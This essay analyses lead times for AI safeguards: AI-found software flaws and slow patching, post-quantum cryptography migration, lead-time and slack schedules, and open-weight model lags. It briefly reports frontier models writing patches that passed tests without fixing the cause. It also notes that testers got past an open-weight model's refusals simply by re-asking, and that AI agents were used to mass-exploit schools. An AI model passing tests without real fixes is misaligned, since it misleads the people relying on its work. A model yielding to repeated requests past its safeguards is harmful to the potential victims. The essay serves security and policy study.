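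AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find software vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

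### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to give selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also searches open-source programs, whose code anyone may inspect, and reports what it finds to their maintainers. It counts this open-source work on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), including some flaws its models found before the launch.

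| Stage | Number of flaws on November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Not counted |

The biggest drop comes at triage, where six outside firms reproduce the flaws and write the reports. By November, they had reviewed only about 17 percent of what the models had found. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service, OSS Scanner, gives free scans to maintainers who are willing to check the results themselves. By November 2, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to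 maintainers, without the outside firms' check. This speeds up reporting but gives more work to the maintainers, who also have to write the patches.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, lists 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches as of May 22. Over the next 164 days, the dashboard's totals grew by about 21 reports and three patches a day, reaching 629 patches, which covered only 12 percent of the reported flaws. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true share is uncertain, because some of those reports may have turned out to be duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic may not know about every patch, but a typical repair seems to take months.

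Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, but 18 days before Anthropic released Fable 5, a comparable model, to the public on June 9, it knew of only 97 patches in open-source software. The head start probably helped large companies more, because they can patch their own products without waiting for volunteers, but there are no public figures to confirm this.

### The dispute over 217 fixes

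On November 9, VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, published a harsh review of Anthropic's Glasswing project, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's ledger, which lists the status of individual flaws. Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813 and its fixes by 15. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared.

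The figure of 217 fixes is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against the dashboard and found that the dashboard's 629 patches include fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. The ledger marks only 217 of the 629 as fixed. Garrity himself notes that Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so slow bookkeeping may partly explain why it gained only 15 fixes in two months. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own software. Even using the count of 629, only about 12 percent of reported flaws have a fix, compared with about 4 percent using 217.

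Garrity is more convincing about the burden on maintainers. The curl project, whose software moves data across the internet, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 it had published, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen says that since October 26 curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many from all sources.

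Anthropic's figure of 94 percent confirmed flaws doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers don't plan to fix. Severity ratings also help less than they should in deciding what to fix first. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

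Garrity also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is mildly reassuring, but the count covers flaws that a defender found and reported, so it is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with their own models.

### Writing and installing patches

AI can also write patches, though less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. The models' patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or passed the tests without fixing the cause.

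Newer models may do better, and six unusually hard flaws aren't a fair sample of everyday repairs. But the researchers' advice to keep skilled engineers in charge seems sound for now. Those engineers often also have to sort through the incoming reports.

Anthropic will nevertheless give maintainers less time to fix flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. It attaches a suggested patch or workaround to its reports where possible.

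A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers without giving them more staff. In May, some had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In November, the company admitted that it had not published some serious flaws whose 90 days had run out, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. If maintainers miss the new deadlines, publication will warn users who can protect themselves in other ways, but it will also help attackers. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for flaws in critical infrastructure and those that require changing a technical standard.

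Even a patch that is released quickly protects only those who install it. Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. A hospital or water company may have to test a patch first, schedule a shutdown or wait for the manufacturer of its equipment. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). An organisation that needs three months for each patch can't do much in that time.

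### Designing post-quantum cryptography

One flaw on Anthropic's dashboard was in wolfSSL, an encryption library, and allowed an attacker to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The maintainers could fix it in their own code. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is much harder to deal with, because it affects every program that uses the method, however well written, and the lasting solution is to replace the method.

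The methods most at risk belong to public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network and lets a computer or person prove their identity with a digital signature. Most systems use RSA or elliptic curves. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers are thought unable to solve in a reasonable time, but that a large quantum computer could solve.

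NIST called for replacement designs in December 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months later. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Researchers spent much of those years trying to break the proposals, since the best reason to trust a method is that many capable people have failed to break it.

AI may speed up these attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature method (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK and no production system was affected, but the same discovery would have been far more expensive after millions of devices had adopted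 the method.

### Why replacement takes longer than design

The table shows how the migration continues after the standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the government and Google dates.

| Step | Date | Years since the call |
|---|---|---|
| NIST calls for proposals | December 2016 | 0 |
| NIST publishes the first standards | August 2024 | 7.7 |
| New purchases for US national security systems must comply | January 1, 2027 | 10 |
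| Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch | First half of 2027 | 10 to 10.5 |
| Google plans to finish its own switch | 2029 | 12 to 13 |
| US federal agencies must finish | 2030 (previously 2035) | 13 to 14 |

Under the old federal deadline, replacement would have taken more than ten years after the standards, which is longer than the design took. An executive order earlier in 2026 cut this to about six years. The first two dates are measured, and the rest are targets or legal deadlines.

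NIST could settle the design by choosing among proposals, but nobody can make the switch for everyone who uses encryption. An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old methods, which are often hidden in products it bought years ago. The NSA asks operators of national security systems to record which algorithms each system uses for keys, signatures and certificates (quoted in Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*).

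The organisation also depends on others. Two computers can use a new way of agreeing on keys only if both support it. Signatures are harder to change, because the authority that issues a certificate and every device that checks it must support the new method. The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. Some older equipment and network rules can't handle signatures that large.

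Some equipment can't be updated and eventually has to be replaced. The NSA wants operators to identify these devices and decide which to deal with first. How long replacement takes depends on budgets and manufacturers.

Confidential data needs protection before anyone can break the old methods, because spies can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are already doing this. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) therefore advises organisations to start by changing how they agree on keys. Many experts had treated signatures as less urgent, because they become unsafe only once someone can forge them. Valsorda thinks the December news makes signatures urgent as well.

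### The undisclosed weaknesses of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately. The same day, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Apple, Microsoft, Google and five other companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

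Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a partial explanation. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected their own switch to those standards to take several more years. They now plan to finish by mid-2027 and to protect their critical systems sooner.

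Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very widely used, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. RSA and a larger curve called P-384 might still be usable for a while. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a serious quantum threat would require a big advance in quantum hardware, and officials mentioned none.

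This is a plausible reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. The NSA asked operators to look for curves other than P-384 and P-521. Garrett points out that the agency usually recommends only one method of each kind, so a method missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed. He at first told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). He then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidance, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026).

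The secrecy makes defenders' work harder, because a company that knew which method was weak could replace that one first. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), companies have to work from official hints, and the experts who know more have promised not to talk. But naming the method would show attackers where to look while most systems still depend on it. Withholding the details for a time seems reasonable, provided the people who run the most important systems get enough information to set priorities.

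### The published lattice results

Anthropic had published separate results on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the methods everyone is supposed to move to. Some coverage confused these results with the undisclosed weaknesses. Otto's article presented the NSA's call as a response to the lattice research, but Anthropic and OpenAI later made clear that the weaknesses are unrelated to it.

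Anthropic described no practical way to break either standard, though it is now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remains confident in its standards. Valsorda calls the lattice result completely theoretical and finds it encouraging, because it suggests that AI companies have attacked the new standards and found nothing worse.

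That is some comfort, but only a few days had passed, and attacks tend to improve. The results give organisations a reason to design systems so that they can change methods again, which is known as crypto-agility. This requires an up-to-date inventory and equipment that accepts updates. Organisations that have both could avoid repeating much of the current migration if ML-KEM or ML-DSA ever needed replacing.

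### What the early start bought

NIST began its programme because of quantum computers, but AI found the new weaknesses in the old methods before a quantum computer could break them. The early start still helped because the replacements use different mathematics. If NIST had waited until December 2026 to ask for designs and worked at the same pace, it would have finished the standards in August 2034. A crash programme would surely have been faster, but it would have had to choose among methods that few people had tried to break.

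The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July, in a passage quoted by Willison, that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes than during a move to new ones. NIST can still reject weak candidates, as HAWK shows, and organisations already have a reason to update their systems. Green's argument assumes that AI doesn't undermine the new methods as well.

The design was ready in time but, despite the early start, much of the installation wasn't. Until they learned of the weaknesses, even Anthropic and OpenAI expected to need several more years to switch, though the standards had been out for more than two years. Other organisations had little reason to hurry, since the federal deadline had been 2035 until earlier that year. Anyone relying on the affected methods is exposed until they switch.

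### Which steps urgency can shorten

Urgency helps most with making decisions and setting priorities. If Anthropic and OpenAI finish by June 30, 2027, the switch will have taken at most 207 days from their announcement. The full switch will have taken longer, because they started work before announcing it, and the date is only a target. Still, their timeline suggests that a company with many engineers and control over its own software can cut years from its schedule when it wants to. Large cloud providers can also switch on new methods for many customers at once.

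Small organisations can't easily copy this. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the challenge would be greatest for critical infrastructure operators and other organisations short of money or staff. Governments could pay for replacement equipment, but manufacturers would still have to build it and technicians install it. From January 2027, the US rule for new national security purchases bars equipment that lacks the new methods, which at least keeps the problem from growing there.

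Hurrying also creates risks. Claude found a memory error in the ML-DSA code of libgcrypt, another widely used encryption library, so a system can adopt a sound new method and still gain a vulnerability from the code that implements it. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommends a "measured approach" for most others. That seems right for a small business whose cloud provider will handle most of the switch. An organisation with secrets that must last for decades has less time, because a later switch can't protect traffic that someone has already copied.

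## Why the times differ and which safeguards must start first

Each of the seven cases could be timed in several ways. The table gives one time for each, measured as nearly as possible from a decision until the protection was working.

| Safeguard | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Kind of evidence | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers (method already invented) | Anthropic decides to use them on its next top model, February 2025 | Activation, May 2025 | At most 3 months | Measured | Expert judgement and attack testing |
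| Public testing body | UK announces its taskforce, April 2023 | First published results, May 2024 | 13 months | Measured | Hiring experts and getting access to models |
| Company security against criminals | Anthropic's first scaling policy, September 2023 | ASL-3 activation, May 2025 | 20 months | Measured, but the company judged its own success | Limits on outgoing data, still preliminary at activation |
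| Security against states | SL5 Task Force's target, May 2025 | Companies can choose SL5, May 2028 | 36 months | Target | Secure buildings and chips |
| DNA screening | President Biden's order, October 2023 | Replacement rule in full force, October 2027 | 48 months | Partly measured, partly a deadline | Replacing the rule after a change of government |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Commission can enforce them, August 2026 | 63 months | Measured | Negotiation |
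| Post-quantum cryptography | NIST's call for designs, December 2016 | US agencies finish switching, 2030 | 13 to 14 years | Design measured, installation a deadline | Installation |

Some of these figures are less reliable than others. The three-month figure for classifiers excludes the research behind them, which took at least seven months. Ordinary software patches belong with the last case but take much less time than new cryptography, roughly three months for a flaw that attackers already exploit.

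After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that "most safety practices require over two years of preparation". They give no times for individual practices. The seven cases narrowly support the claim, with four fitting it. The three quicker cases are those that a single company or government could start alone.

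### Causes of delay

The number of parties that have to agree best matches the order of the safeguards in the table. One company decided on the classifiers and on ASL-3, and one government founded the British institute. Each of these took 20 months or less. All the slower safeguards needed the consent or work of many others, such as chipmakers, successive administrations, the EU's institutions or nearly everyone who uses encryption.

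The time a safeguard takes probably depends more on how many parties can block it than on how many take part. The EU's Code of Practice had almost 1,000 participants but took less than a quarter as long as the first AI standard, apparently because only the standard needed its participants' agreement. The time varies even when the same parties must agree. Parliament and the Council took 39 months to bring the AI Act into force but only about eight to postpone part of it, when the question was narrow and a deadline was close.

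Construction explains only part of the difference in times. Security against states (SL5) requires shielded buildings and new chips, and some equipment can't run the new encryption methods. But the AI Act and the DNA rule needed little or no construction, and both have longer times in the table than SL5. Physical work matters mainly because urgency does little to speed it up, whereas frightened legislators can pass a bill in weeks. For example, a chipmaker can't add a security feature to a chip it has already manufactured.

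When a safeguard depends on unfinished research, its lead time is unpredictable, though not always long. Once Anthropic had a working method for classifiers, it could make a new version in under an hour. NIST's cryptographic standards took more than seven years, partly because researchers needed time to attack the candidates. The SL5 draft calls for reliable detection of poisoned training data, but nobody knows how to do that, so nobody can reliably say when it will be ready. But ASL-3 relied mostly on established methods and still took 20 months.

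The last explanation, existing authority, accounts for the fastest and slowest cases. The US Commerce Department used a 2018 law to get two models off the market within hours, while the British and American testing bodies, founded more than two and a half years ago, still can't require developers to hand over a model. The White House wrote its first DNA framework in 182 days because it already controlled the research funding. This explanation overlaps with the first, since a body with authority needs agreement from fewer others.

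Safeguards that one office can create quickly are also easy to withdraw. President Trump ended Biden's DNA framework with an order, and Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause. Agreements that take longer to reach should last longer because more parties have to undo them, although the EU's postponement suggests that this isn't reliable.

Some of the delay was also a choice. Lawmakers built notice periods into the AI Act that account for 24 of its 63 months. Anthropic and OpenAI expected to need several more years to replace their cryptography, but after finding weaknesses in the old methods, they planned to finish in about seven months. Seven cases are too few to separate all these causes, because the slow ones tend to share several.

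### A schedule with the threshold 24 months away

Suppose that a dangerous capability will arrive in 24 months and that work on every safeguard starts today. The slack is the time left over when the safeguard is ready:

slack = months until the capability arrives − lead time in months

If the result is negative, its size is the length of the exposure gap. The table also gives the slack for thresholds 12 and 48 months away, because nobody would know the exact date.

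| Safeguard | Lead time | Slack at 12 months | Slack at 24 months | Slack at 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 3 | +9 | +21 | +45 |
| Company security | 20 | −8 | +4 | +28 |
| Security against states | 36 | −24 | −12 | +12 |
| Statute, from proposal to enforcement | 63 | −51 | −39 | −15 |
| Security against states, activation only | 6 | +6 | +18 | +42 |

With 24 months to go, a company could wait 21 months before starting on its classifiers and four months before starting its security programme. Work on security against state attackers should have started at least a year ago, and work on the statute more than three years ago. The statute is late in all three columns, but these use the EU's lead time. California's much weaker law took about 23 months to go from first bill to binding duties, which would leave about one month of slack in the 24-month case.

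The last row assumes that the secure buildings, chips and vetted staff already exist, so only the Task Force's six-month activation remains. The slack then rises from −12 months to +18. This understates the benefit, because the Task Force's 36 months cover only the time until companies have the option of SL5 and exclude activation. A company with nothing in place would need about 42 months in all and would finish 18 months late.

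Negative slack doesn't prove that the existing safeguards are inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to assess each change and respond. If the response takes longer, older restrictions may still cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back. The gap between capability and control widens only if capability grows faster:

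dC(AI)/dt > dC(control)/dt

A company that reaches SL5 a year late is still protected against criminals in the meantime, but it is exposed to states. How much that exposure matters depends on what the model can do and who wants it.

### How much warning an if-then commitment needs

The schedule assumed that work starts today. Under an if-then commitment, a developer may wait for credible evidence that the capability is coming. Call the warning time *W* and the lead time *L*. If work begins when the evidence appears, the capability arrives after *W* months and the safeguard after *L* months. The exposure gap is *L* − *W* if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The commitment therefore protects only if

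*W* ≥ *L*

With six months of warning, a three-month classifier project would finish in time, but a 20-month security programme would be 14 months late. SL5 would be 36 months late if the company had prepared nothing and needed the full 42 months. If only activation remained, SL5 would be ready exactly on time.

A developer can get around the rule by halting development until the safeguard is ready, which replaces the exposure gap with a pause. But it has to halt before the model gains the dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a policy that halts development only after a model has crossed the critical threshold. By then the company already has a dangerous model on its servers, perhaps without adequate safeguards. The policy also requires the company only to specify the safeguards, not to show that they are sufficient. Competitors can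 also continue development while the company halts.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a threshold. In such cases the evidence arrives with the model, so the warning time, *W*, is close to zero.

Better tests would help, but they are getting harder to build. Painter described METR's attempt to write AI research tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours, and Painter expected they might soon master tasks of that length. If every model passes a test, evaluators can't use it to anticipate the next capability. Painter suggested watching other signs, such as incident reports or how much a company's own researchers use its models.

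Another solution is to give each safeguard its own trigger. A company could start on classifiers when a model comes close to the threshold, but choose data-centre sites and talk to chipmakers years earlier, on much weaker evidence. Clymer and colleagues make a similar proposal for AI research, in which companies tighten controls step by step as AI agents take over more of the work. Separate triggers seem more realistic than one threshold for everything, because no single piece of evidence is likely to come early enough to plan a data centre and also be strong enough to justify a pause.

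### Why the slowest safeguard doesn't always come first

Being furthest behind in the schedule doesn't by itself make the statute the first priority, because the schedule leaves out how much harm each safeguard would prevent, what it costs and whether it will still address the danger once it is ready.

Cost is a good reason to start only part of a slow safeguard. Asking a chipmaker for a security feature, or picking a site that a company could later convert, costs far less than full SL5. These steps also lose the most value if they come late. Moving all research onto an isolated network is expensive and can wait until activation.

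Starting early also means designing for a danger that nobody has seen yet. The rules for general-purpose models are now the part of the AI Act most relevant to dangerous capabilities, but the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from public health. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it didn't allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread without having symptoms.

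Dependence between safeguards can matter more than either cost or obsolescence. Classifiers run on the provider's servers, so they protect little once someone has stolen the weights. Against a state that can steal them, the company needs both classifiers and strong security, and the combined lead time is the longer of the two, including the six months to activate SL5:

max(3, 36 + 6) = 42 months

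Finishing the classifiers sooner would not stop that state. It would still protect against anyone who misuses the model through the ordinary product, which is a good reason to build them first. Security alone is not enough either, because even a perfectly guarded model is dangerous if a jailbreak can get the same help from it. DNA screening works even if both the classifiers and the security fail.

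If the stages have to follow one another, their times add up. A government that can't hire inspectors until a law has passed has to allow time for both the law and the hiring. Britain avoided this by hiring without waiting for a law.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to rank what governments should prepare without forecasting which crisis will come. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of threat and judged whether each government capability would help, whether it had a substitute and whether officials could use it in time. In most cases, officials could use a capability in time only if they had prepared it beforehand. In some scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Biological scenarios required fewer capabilities, and governments could partly rely on institutions they already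 had.

The team then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. When the team counted only capabilities that could decisively change the outcome, containing a deployed model qualified in 32 percent of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions in only 4 percent. The pilot was small, covering 13 of 65 capabilities with at most two ratings of each, and the researchers treat the ranking as tentative. The results suggest that governments could start on coordination before they agree on which danger worries them most, but they would still need to prepare containment separately.

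### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this reasoning to government. They want democracies to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Companies would report to the government on their most advanced models, whistleblowers would get legal protection, and public bodies would test models and set security standards. Governments would also hire more experts than they currently need, and perhaps keep a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency.

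They argue mainly that a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably be too late, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years. A government that prepared these in advance could activate them quickly, as the Task Force hopes to do for SL5. Events in 2026 support this argument. After three years of hiring, the British institute could assess a new model within days, while the United States restricted two models with little apparent input from its own testers.

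Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a milder form of the argument, in which the testers and monitoring systems that a government paid for in the 2020s would still have been useful if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050.

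The argument is convincing about money but less so about people. Winter and Bullock consider talent the most important part of government capacity, and the few people who can test the best models can't work on every project that has a 5 percent chance of helping. The thousandfold return would justify almost any measure, so it can't help a government choose among them. A team is also harder to maintain than a secure building. CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026, and a government that builds a team too early has to keep paying its members and replacing those who leave until the danger arrives.

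Winter and Bullock also take seriously the risk of making rules too early. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock call the $100 million limit more or less obsolete by then, which is a little strong, since it would still have covered the most expensive American models. But changing the limit would have required a new bill, so the example supports their recommendation that an agency write and update such definitions. Bad rules can also prevent research and keep companies from building defensive tools, and nobody can measure that damage.

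They also admit that a government could abuse its new capacity, which is partly why they don't propose wider emergency powers. They point to the Department of War, which in their view appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

Because of this caution, Winter and Bullock's specific proposals would help a government find out that a model is dangerous but wouldn't give it a new power to stop the model, and legal powers take longer to put in place than anything else in the schedule. In June 2026 the US government lacked such a power and used export controls instead, which were a poor fit for the problem. A conditional law, which Winter and Bullock mention only briefly, might solve this. Legislators would pass it now, but it would take effect only if a defined event occurred, so they could debate its limits,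 including court review, before an emergency. The law might need changing before anyone used it, but even an outdated power with clear limits seems better than an improvised one with few limits.

### Whether AI shortens lead times

AI might also speed up the safeguards, which would make the problem easier. It has clearly sped up some tasks, such as finding jailbreaks and software flaws.

Finished safeguards haven't sped up nearly as much. An October 2026 report found that AI wasn't yet improving productivity across the whole software development process, because developers mostly use it to write code faster (covered in Hale, 2026, *'Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner'*). According to *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026), reviewing that code is the next bottleneck. The same pattern appears on a large scale in open-source software, where by November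 maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws that Claude models had found.

The causes of delay make this unsurprising. AI helps most with research, coding and testing. It can draft a standard, but it can't make national standards bodies accept the draft, and it can't give a testing institute legal powers. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) blamed slow preparations on infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk, neither of which faster programming would fix.

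Better AI may eventually be more help with some problems, which is a reason to leave them until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts this argument in many cases but gives two exceptions. Some dangers will arrive before AI can help with them, and some solutions have to start early. For example, countries may agree to share power only while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

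AI also shortens the time defenders have. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes a test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Criminals have done something similar outside the laboratory. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on August 31, 2026, when one person set a few hundred AI agents to work exploiting flaws in a print-management program. The flaws had been public for four days. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in less than four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

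A school that took a typical three months to install patches would have been about three months too late. For software, AI has probably cut warning time more than lead time. Attackers can use every hour that AI saves them, while defenders still have to wait for reviewers, manufacturers and planned shutdowns.

### The lag of open-weight models

Classifiers and company security limit access to one company's model. They no longer limit access to a particular capability once someone releases an open-weight model that has it, so they can restrict that capability for at most the time between the two models.

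Britain's AI Security Institute published its first analysis of this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The analysis compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where they must carry out a long attack. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. In 2025 the institute had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

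Other estimates are similar. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

A lag of four to seven months seems a reasonable working figure for hacking, though some comparisons suggest that the lag has almost disappeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. But it trailed both on a test of building attacks, and Epoch AI's broader index still put it about half a year behind. CAISI judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The four-to-seven-month figure may not apply to biology, which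 AISI didn't test.

Open-weight models also come with weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI also tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. One long simulated attack cost about $1.19 with that model and $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models they resembled. Governments also have less control over open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary White House framework doesn't cover them so far.

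The lag between closed and open-weight models gives society some extra warning, but only enough for the fastest safeguards. In the schedule, a closed model crosses the threshold in month 24, so a comparable open-weight model would follow between months 28 and 31. DNA screening, which takes 48 months, would still be 17 to 20 months late. A patch that takes three months would be ready in time even if work didn't start until month 24.

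Companies try to use this period by giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out when such a head start succeeds. The defenders have to deploy their protection before the public release and before attackers get a comparable model some other way. If the deployment and the attackers' search both have exponentially distributed times, the chance of success is

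P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is one divided by the defenders' average deployment time, λ is one divided by the attackers' average search time, and τ is the length of the head start, with all times in years. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of about 12.6 months to find a substitute. The last column uses six months instead, which is closer to the measured lag.

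| Average deployment time | Head start | Chance of success, attackers need 12.6 months | Chance of success, attackers need 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63 days | 46% | 43% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 74% | 63% |
| 1 month | 63 days | 83% | 78% |

The 63 days run from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. The calculation covers one typical defender and ignores faulty patches and leaks, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Under both assumptions, though, deploying three times as fast helps more than nearly tripling the head start.

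A longer head start can also hurt the defenders it leaves out. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state can steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital may have to wait. A company that withholds a model to help defenders should therefore check which defenders have access and how quickly they can install fixes for the flaws they find. The harm to excluded defenders alone doesn't justify immediate release, because wide access also helps many less capable attackers and nobody can recall published weights.
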